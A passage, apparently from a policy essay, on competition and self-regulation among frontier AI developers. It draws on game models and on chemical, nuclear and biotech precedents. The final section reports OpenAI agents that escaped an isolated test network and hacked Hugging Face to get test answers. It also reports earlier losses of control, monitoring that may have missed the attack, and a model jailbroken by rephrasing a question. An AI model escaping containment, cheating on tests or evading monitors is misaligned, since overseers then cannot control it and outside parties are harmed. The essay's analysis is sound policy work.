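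The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values a disaster at 0, winning safely at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to the latter view in September 2026, when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

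Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s − d > s(1 − e), or s > d/e. The leader can't go above d/e without losing, so it chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70 percent of the time.

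Adding teams makes this worse because it shrinks the lead. With n teams of random capability, the best team's average lead over the second best is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

Information about capability also does harm. If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. The table applies both formulas with μ = 2.

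| Teams | Chance of disaster, e = 1, capabilities unknown | e = 1, capabilities known | e = 0.5, capabilities unknown | e = 0.5, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 0% | 32% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 60% | 65% |

A team that cuts safety without knowing its position in the race accepts a definite extra risk for a slightly better chance of winning. But a team that knows it is just behind needs only a small cut to take the lead, and the leader has to cut as well to stay in front. The added safety in races with a wide lead doesn't offset these cuts, because no team can be more than completely safe.

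Frontier AI is closer to the columns in which teams know one another's capabilities, because independent testers publish scores within days of a launch. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to powerful AI first. In the model, keeping that promise would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them, but OpenAI has continued to compete.

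The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model's assumptions distort the danger. It exaggerates the danger by assuming that teams can't negotiate, that safety never helps a team win, and that there is one race with one winner. Real developers sell several generations of models side by side, and a careless one can lose customers before the next launch. The model also understates the danger by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, when a company in fifth place could release something dangerous. Finally, the teams learn about rivals' capabilities but never about their precautions. Knowing that a rival is keeping its promises could make an agreement easier, so the result doesn't count against opening developers to inspection.

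### What would make cooperation pay

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make a company in such a race more likely to cooperate: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if they do, a small loss if others don't, little to gain from cheating, and a bad outcome for everyone if all cheat.

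Each of these corresponds to a number in a simple calculation. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back a model, and one thinks the other will hold back with probability p. That developer gets R if both hold back, S if it alone holds back, T if it alone releases, and P if both release. Holding back has the higher expected payoff when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P.

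With R = 10, T = 8, S = 0 and P = 4, a developer should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If it lost less by holding back alone, so that S rose to 2, the threshold would fall to one-half. Short delays are therefore easier to agree on than long ones.

Trust doesn't help, however, if T is greater than R and P is greater than S, because the developer then does better by releasing even if it is certain that the rival will hold back. That is the true prisoner's dilemma, and many people describe the AI race that way. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead, as Quartz reported. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, companies need penalties or repeated dealings to bring T below R before better relations between them can help. Askell and her colleagues identify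 what to change, but not whether anyone can change it enough.

Cooperation also carries a legal risk. Felstead points out that an agreement to pause could count as a restriction of output under US antitrust law. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on how competitors could work together. Felstead thinks the possibility of a lawsuit alone may deter companies from cooperating, and he proposes legislation and official guidance to protect genuine safety work.

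### What competition did to written promises

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

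Anthropic's policy already had a similar provision. The company reasoned that once a rival had released a dangerous model, releasing its own would add little risk. That may be true of any one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company ends up influencing everyone's standards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would slow the decline in standards but not prevent it.

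Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in February 2025. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies applied them, and wrote that its own adoption "may depend on" whether others did the same. Its September 2025 revision extended the framework to models that manipulate people or resist shutdown, but kept this condition.

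Anthropic made the biggest change. Its original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports its main argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose influence over how the technology developed.

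Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The US government had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the protections Anthropic would need at higher levels were more than any single company could provide. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

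The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on, and adds regular reports on its models' risks.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic made its pledge to pause when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped it at $380 billion. The timing doesn't prove that money caused the change, but each increase in value did make a pause more expensive. Anthropic's defence is partly reasonable, since an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a pledge it expects to break. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing is against the company's interests, and Anthropic withdrew this one before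 the most expensive safeguards were required.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own, but the delay shows that this was too pessimistic. A delay that the company chooses freely still does less for cooperation than a commitment, because rivals can't count on another delay.

Anthropic's new waiting period suggests how much restraint a leading company will accept alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later models. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic's own delay is roughly a fifth of that.

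### The calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, the companies were saying openly that competition stopped them from slowing down. On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had just said in a report that no single lab or company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

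Employees followed on July 28 with a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 early signers wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that automation. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, although Meta's chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown. The number of signers soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

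The petition asked the government, not the companies, to lead in creating the means to slow down later, but it committed nobody to doing so. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government got involved. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) similarly called on all frontier labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify.

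OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reported that OpenAI had by then paused some of its work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bessent answered, "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't.

So far each company has acted separately. In its October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, which would add to policies against releasing dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

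### The case that profit favours safety

Safety work doesn't always put a developer at a disadvantage in the race. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training a model to do what its users want is a safety technique, and it also made the product better. Businesses have good reason to avoid a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. Amodei says that customers and recruits sometimes reward responsible practices.

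But customers mainly protect themselves. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't harm the bank, but it gains little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a weapon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt other people. Market pressure does much less to prevent the second kind, which includes most of the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover.

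The US government, a very large customer, has even punished restraint. Anthropic refused to allow some lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

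Lawsuits can hold companies liable for harm to outsiders, and they have changed products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, weeks after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Zuckerberg relies heavily on this kind of pressure when he argues that developers don't need a coordinated slowdown.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns, because the company can't lose more than that. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion. A company worth $1 trillion would expect to lose at most $10 billion, so it would have reason to spend only half as much on prevention as the danger justifies. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If the accident killed most of humanity, the survivors would probably be unable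 to sue. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but doesn't think it is enough alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Insurers could in principle fill part of the gap by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more, as the nuclear operators' mutual insurer does. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI accident, and perhaps the whole insurance industry couldn't either. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that a specialised insurer covering a few large developers could make them safer, preferably one that the developers owned jointly. He doesn't expect one to form unless the government requires developers to buy catastrophe cover. Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a developer with cover has less to lose from an accident, so the scheme helps only if the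 insurer's checks outweigh that effect.

Stock-market disclosure gives investors more information. Anthropic spent about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its October prospectus on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company that misleads them about such risks. But disclosure works through share prices, and shareholders may care more about lost sales than about danger to others. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts might turn against the company if OpenAI released a stronger model while Anthropic waited.

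Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when it announced its delay on November 30. That is encouraging, but it was only one day's trading, and investors may have been reacting to something else, such as Amodei's proposals for regulation or hints of a powerful new model. Shareholders also have limited power to overrule Amodei. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust without a financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Few companies have that protection, so Anthropic's delay is little evidence that others could do the same.

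The condition is partly met. Staff, testing and classifiers cost little compared with revenue, and the leading developer could afford to wait six weeks. No developer has shown that it can afford to wait several months alone, and no company can afford the strongest security. The condition would count as met if a developer that was not in the lead held back a finished model for several months and kept most of its customers, or if insurers began basing developers' premiums on their safety. It would count as unmet if Anthropic cut its delay short because a rival overtook it, or if a developer weakened its safeguards under one of the rival-release clauses.

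## A reputation the whole industry shares

Nuclear operators paid for INPO partly because an accident at one company's reactor would have hurt all the others, which gave each company a selfish reason to spend money on its rivals' safety. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described firms in this position as sharing a reputation commons, meaning that one firm's failure harms them all because outsiders cannot tell them apart. As with the shared pasture in Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", any firm can damage the reputation while the others bear much of the loss.

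In 1996 the economist Jean Tirole explained why members of a group share a reputation. Outsiders see each member's conduct imperfectly, so they judge each member partly by what they know of the group, and a newcomer can suffer for what earlier members did. Tirole was writing about people within a single firm, and Barnett and King, among other researchers, extended his reasoning to firms within an industry.

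Suppose careful firms have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year and careless firms have a 10 percent chance. An outsider can't see which firms are careless, and thinks it equally likely that 20 percent or 60 percent of them are, so the outsider gives each firm a 40 percent chance of being careless. If firm A then has an accident, the outsider should raise that estimate to 87 percent for A. The estimate for its rival B should also rise, to 48 percent, even though B has done nothing, because the accident makes it more likely that 60 percent of firms are careless. B can protect itself only by showing how careful it is.

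Shared punishment differs from shared blame because it can reach a firm that nobody blames. The US government couldn't work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Regulators often write one water pollution rule for a whole industry because that is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption. Campaigners against poor working conditions boycotted Nike and Starbucks, although Barnett and King note that the two companies' suppliers were no worse than those of their rivals. Any other shoe or coffee company could have been the target. A firm with an excellent record can escape shared blame by letting outsiders inspect it, but that won't exempt it from a general law.

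### Accidents and other firms' share prices

Economists had measured spillover, the loss one firm's accident causes to others in its industry, before anyone looked for it in the chemical industry. In one study that Barnett and King cite, a recall by one drug company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company that issued the recall.

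Barnett and King studied 735 firms with chemical businesses between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for accidents, found 359 candidates and kept 92, all of which had injured or killed somebody. They excluded Bhopal as too extreme, along with accidents that coincided with other important news about the company.

For each accident, they calculated how far every other firm's shares departed from their usual movement with the market, which they estimated from about a year of earlier trading. If a share usually rises 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent, but rises only 0.2 percent on one such day, its abnormal return that day is minus 1 percent. They added up each firm's abnormal returns over the five days after each accident, which gave 30,751 totals.

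The accidents worried investors. An average accident, which injured three or four workers, lowered the responsible firm's share price by about 1.4 percent, and a death lowered it by another 2.6 percent.

Barnett and King used a regression to estimate how each of several factors affected the other firms, holding the rest constant. The factors included how many workers the accident had hurt, whether a firm had a plant in the same narrow line of business, and whether the accident came before Bhopal, between Bhopal and Responsible Care, or later. The table shows the estimated loss to a firm in the same line of business.

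| Period | Share of the observations | Loss from an average accident at another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | 4% | About 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 17% | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | 79% | Negligible |

Between Bhopal and the code, an ordinary accident at one firm cost a $10 billion rival about $110 million. Bhopal seems to have changed how investors reacted to later accidents. A Monsanto manager said at the time that even a minor spill had become front-page news.

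The change after Bhopal is less certain than 30,751 observations might suggest. All the observations for one accident come from the same five days, when chemical shares tend to move together, so the number of accidents matters more. If each accident contributed a similar number of firms, the figure for the years before Bhopal rests on only about four accidents. The improvement after 1989 rests on many more, though it could have other causes. Barnett and King found no significant sign that the memory of Bhopal had faded. But plants had begun reporting their toxic releases to the government in 1987, and better public information could have calmed investors even without the code.

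A further result makes the code a more likely cause. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the chemical association cost other firms 0.81 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Under the code, it cost them 0.27 points less than one at a non-member. Once Barnett and King allowed for this, the general improvement after 1989 shrank from 0.92 points to 0.27 and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore came from milder reactions to accidents at member firms. When an accident happened at another firm, investors treated members no better than non-members, so non-members benefited without following the code.

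### Repairing a reputation without reducing pollution

Responsible Care had not made its members cut pollution any faster than other firms, so something else must have reassured investors. Barnett and King think it was outreach. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and ran a "war room" to help members respond to accidents. One city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears after touring an Exxon plant in his city.

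Tours could work because people react to what an accident seems to reveal as well as to the harm it does. Barnett and King cite the risk researchers Slovic and Weber, who point out that a train wreck can kill many people without alarming the public much, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear waste site or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people see it as a sign of worse to come.

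Barnett and King write that outreach may improve relations with outsiders "regardless of the performance of the member firms". If so, an industry can repair its reputation, and satisfy the companies that paid for the code, without becoming less harmful to the public. Talking to a plant's neighbours costs much less than rebuilding the plant, and it also reduces the pressure that made the firms act.

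The evidence doesn't go that far, because Barnett and King measured share prices and not how much outreach each company did. Investors may also have been right to worry less, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents at members' plants, although their estimate of the size of the effect was uncertain. Some of the reassurance was accurate information that people living beside a chemical plant ought to have. But share prices don't show whether an industry is safer or just explains itself better, so they are poor evidence that self-regulation protects the public.

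### Why a shared reputation can weaken care

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to police one another, but it can also make each of them less careful. Trout counts this among the distortions in the frontier AI industry. He says "an AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, which creates a collective action problem.

Suppose an accident does $1 billion of damage to reputations and a precaution costing $300 million would certainly prevent it. If outsiders can identify the careless firm and blame only that firm, it stands to lose the whole $1 billion, so it takes the precaution. If they blame five similar firms equally, it stands to lose only $200 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. Each of the five faces the same choice, so there are five accidents and each firm loses $1 billion in all. They would all be better off agreeing to take the precaution, if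 they could stop one another from free riding.

Outsiders rarely spread the blame so evenly. In the chemical industry, the firm at fault lost about 1.4 percent of its value, while others in its line of business lost 1.1 percent when spillover was at its worst. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers the whole period and the second only five years of it. If five firms of equal value lost at these rates, the one at fault would bear about a quarter of the total loss.

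How much a shared reputation weakens a firm's incentive to be careful depends on where customers go. If they can tell the firms apart, many will leave the careless one for a rival, which is a severe penalty. If they distrust the whole industry, the careless firm keeps its position relative to its competitors. Sometimes, though, rivals' losses do not reduce the careless firm's own. It then has as much reason to be careful as it would without a shared reputation, but still less than the industry would like.

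Trout links the reputation problem to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for everyone because each can take a risky step without the others' consent. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 percent. One developer's mistake can harm the reputation of all five, even if the other four are careful.

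A shared reputation therefore makes a joint agreement more valuable to firms and more necessary. Sharing a reputation helps the public if the firms can enforce precautions on one another. Without enforcement, the public may be better off when outsiders can see which firm was careless and punish it alone.

### One developer's failure and the others

Developers do fear that an incident at one company would hurt the others. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's October share-sale filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation. The company said this could hurt its business even if its own models were not at fault. Lawyers list every plausible danger in such filings, so the warning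 shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously but not how large it thinks the loss would be.

The best test so far of whether AI developers share a reputation came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that within days Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and many others had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. The models that broke in were closed, but the companies worried about a ban because open-weight models were only a few months behind and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Although everyone knew which company was at fault, firms that had nothing to do with the break-in still expected to suffer for it.

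Dozens of companies, again led by Nvidia, also formed an alliance to build open-source tools for defending against hackers. As with the chemical industry after Bhopal, an accident at one firm drew its rivals into a joint effort. The tools may be useful, but neither the letter nor the alliance required OpenAI or anyone else to contain its models better during testing.

Much of the public hostility to AI isn't aimed at a particular developer either. Gizmodo reported before Anthropic's share sale that politicians on both sides were increasingly campaigning against AI, and that there had been disruptive protests against AI and its data centres. Voters who object to a data centre's use of land and water would probably object just as much if every model were safe, so only part of this hostility is a spillover from safety failures.

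Share prices offer little evidence yet of whether frontier AI developers share a reputation. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, OpenAI has put off its listing, and advertising has a large influence on the shares of Google and Meta. In June an analyst at the research firm PitchBook predicted in *Anthropic* (2026) that any bad news in Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately affect the other's value, but that forecast concerned profit margins, not accidents. Even when enough developers have listed shares, one incident won't show whether they share a reputation. The five-day abnormal returns in Barnett and King's data had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, about nine times the largest spillover they found, and they needed dozens of accidents to detect the effect.

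The theory gives reason to think that developers also share a reputation more than chemical firms did. They build their models with similar methods, so if one company's model deceives its testers or escapes, the next company's might too. Few people understand how any of these systems work, so by Slovic and Weber's reasoning, the public could take even a small incident as a warning about all of them and become greatly alarmed.

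### The company that sells safety

Other evidence suggests that outsiders can tell developers apart, or think they can. Ortutay reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a company spokesperson also calls for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases together. The two positions are compatible because a reputation for safety can win customers from rivals but can't protect the company from a law provoked by an accident at another developer.

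Governments have also punished Anthropic alone. The Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses, so that case is weak evidence about accidents. A case from June is more relevant. Fortune (2026) describes media reports that Amazon researchers got a newly released Anthropic model, Fable, to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, took this to the White House, and an export control followed. Once officials had specific information about one company's model, they could act against that company alone, much as Tirole's reasoning would predict.

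Critics singled out Anthropic too. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety brand to court investors and employees while weakening its pledges, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want it stopped (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

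The signatories say Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", but in February, when the company dropped its commitment to pause, it published its reasons. The charge that it races to build what it warns about is harder to answer, since Amodei concedes that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field.

The organisers say that Anthropic's rivals are racing as well, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself" as a safety company. OpenAI's models had caused the year's best-known accident, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed a statement about Anthropic four months after OpenAI's models broke into his own company. In the boycotts of Nike and Starbucks, every firm in the industry ran some risk of being the next target. Here, a developer could lower its risk by making no claims about safety. Criticism of this kind can keep a company honest, but it may also lead competitors to promise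 less, because a developer that never pledged to pause could not be criticised for weakening that pledge.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But new shares often jump on their first day, and nobody knows how far these would have risen without the statement. Business customers could move to a rival, so they would be better judges of whether Anthropic's reputation for safety is worth anything.

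The condition is partly met. Developers expect a disaster at one company to bring laws and public anger on all of them, and their reaction to the Hugging Face break-in fits that expectation. But officials and critics can also single out one developer, and Anthropic competes partly by claiming to be safer than the rest. The condition would count as met if an accident at one developer measurably cut the sales or share prices of several others, or led to a law that restricted them all. It would count as missing if customers responded to a serious accident by moving to the responsible developer's rivals.

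## Whether a disaster must come first

Nuclear operators shared a reputation for years before they did much to protect it. Rees describes safety practices at American plants as appalling until the accident at Three Mile Island pushed the industry to reform. Similar histories in chemicals and oil suggest that firms regulate themselves effectively only after a catastrophe. If so, frontier AI developers could meet every other condition and still do little until a disaster occurred.

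### How an accident brings rivals together

A disaster at one firm can change the minds of managers elsewhere, who tend to think their own firm's good record protects it. After Three Mile Island, INPO's founding chairman concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", as Barnett and King report. A Dow Chemical vice president recalled learning from Bhopal that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer when another had an accident.

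Disasters also make later accidents more expensive for the whole industry. After Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover chemical operations, even ones that posed no hazard to the public, and investors reacted more sharply to ordinary accidents. Suppose a joint inspection scheme costs each firm $5 million a year and prevents one accident at a rival every ten years. If a rival's accident costs each of the other firms $20 million, the scheme saves each firm an average of $2 million a year, which is less than it costs. If a disaster raises the cost of a rival's accident to $100 million, the scheme saves each firm $10 million a year, twice what it costs.

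Finally, a disaster brings closer attention from regulators. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for several months and made companies adopt safety management programmes that had been voluntary. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the 1979 accident with opening the nuclear industry to broad scrutiny, but adds that a Republican Congress targeted that scrutiny in the 1990s. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) complains that some safety issues the NRC had ranked as high priority stayed open for nearly 20 years. Both are critics of the industry, but their complaint fits the theory. Attention fades, so firms have a limited time to build something that will outlast it, as INPO did with help from the insurers.

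### From accident to industry body

| Disaster | What the industry set up | Delay | Hold over members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 9 months | Inspections, grades and possible loss of insurance |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Responsible Care, late 1989 | 5 years | Little beyond peer pressure |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | American Petroleum Institute's environmental code, 1990 | About a year | No inspections like INPO's |
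| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Center for Offshore Safety, March 2011 | 11 months | Approves auditors, but companies can stay out |

The number of deaths doesn't explain the delays. Bhopal killed thousands of people in India and the American chemical industry took five years to adopt its code, while Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time and the utilities acted within nine months. The nuclear accident happened in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the industry what to do about it. Five years slightly overstates the chemical industry's delay, since parts of Responsible Care began soon after Bhopal, according to Barnett and King.

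A disaster is clearly not enough to make self-regulation work. The oil industry had two within 21 years, and the code that followed the first did not prevent the second. Responsible Care followed the deadliest industrial accident on record, yet its members did not cut pollution faster than other firms.

Harm alone doesn't guarantee even a weak scheme. Nash cites a 1998 estimate that side effects of medicines killed more than 100,000 people a year, yet drug companies had no plans for an industry code because they saw no need for one. Patients notice when a medicine helps them, while few people knowingly buy anything from a bulk chemical maker. AI developers are closer to the drug companies in this respect because millions of people use their products directly. The public might therefore forgive them a good deal of harm.

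### Rules that came before a disaster

Some industries have regulated themselves without first having a catastrophe of their own. Hotel owners at Niagara Falls limited development while the scenery was still intact, and Barnett and King cite research finding that this helped nearby hotels survive. American forestry companies adopted a code in 1994 after their own polling showed that about 55 percent of people doubted that the industry managed forests sustainably.

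Chemical distributors adopted an unusually strict code in 1991. Manufacturers had begun auditing them under Responsible Care, each in its own way, and the distributors preferred one common audit. Nash reports that the distributors' association suspended several members for missing the first deadline, expelled three in 1995 for refusing to take part, and later expelled nine more for refusing inspections. Bhopal was an indirect source of the pressure on distributors, but they were responding to customers and suppliers who could take their business elsewhere.

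The best-known precaution came from biologists, who in the early 1970s learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, but held off after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked biologists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most. No one is known to have broken the pause.

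In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he gave two patients an unapproved gene treatment in 1980.

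No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research. This is poor evidence that the rules worked, because later studies showed that most of the experiments were much safer than biologists had feared, and the government relaxed the guidelines within a few years. The scientists' conduct is better evidence that self-regulation can work without a disaster, since they gave up experiments they wanted to do while the danger was still hypothetical. But they had little to lose by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months, and hardly anyone was yet selling a product. The laboratories were also few, and most had the same funder. Developers who delay a frontier model give up billions of dollars, and no single funder can punish a developer that goes ahead.

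DNA synthesis is a closer parallel because the firms are commercial rivals. They make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to compare orders with a database of dangerous organisms and to check their customers' identities. Nobody had used synthetic DNA in an attack, but the firms did have a related disaster to consider, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. In 2006 a British journalist had also bought a piece of smallpox DNA by post.

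Screening probably stops careless or unskilled buyers, but companies outside the consortium could sell without it. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them. The consortium is evidence that rivals can agree on a cheap precaution before a disaster, but not that they will pay for one strong enough to stop a determined attacker.

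### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Willison recounts that the company did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own.

OpenAI (2026) said it was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, inside a network that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the agent had not run amok but had cheated to do what it was told. On that account, an ordinary test with an ordinary goal was enough to produce the attack.

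OpenAI tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow its research, and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. Altman said the security breach had forced the company to pause model training and was the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. The company paused again in September after another agent escaped.

Two lawsuits followed. In one, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court on September 29 to bar OpenAI from knowingly causing its agents to enter other people's computers (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

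California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, asking the court to order changes at the company, take away profits from the practices he objects to, and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, recounts Bonta's allegations that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in testing. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped.

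The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. Bonta says OpenAI now claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, days later. If he is right, OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack, and the industry learned of it only because Hugging Face noticed it.

### A disaster, a warning or neither

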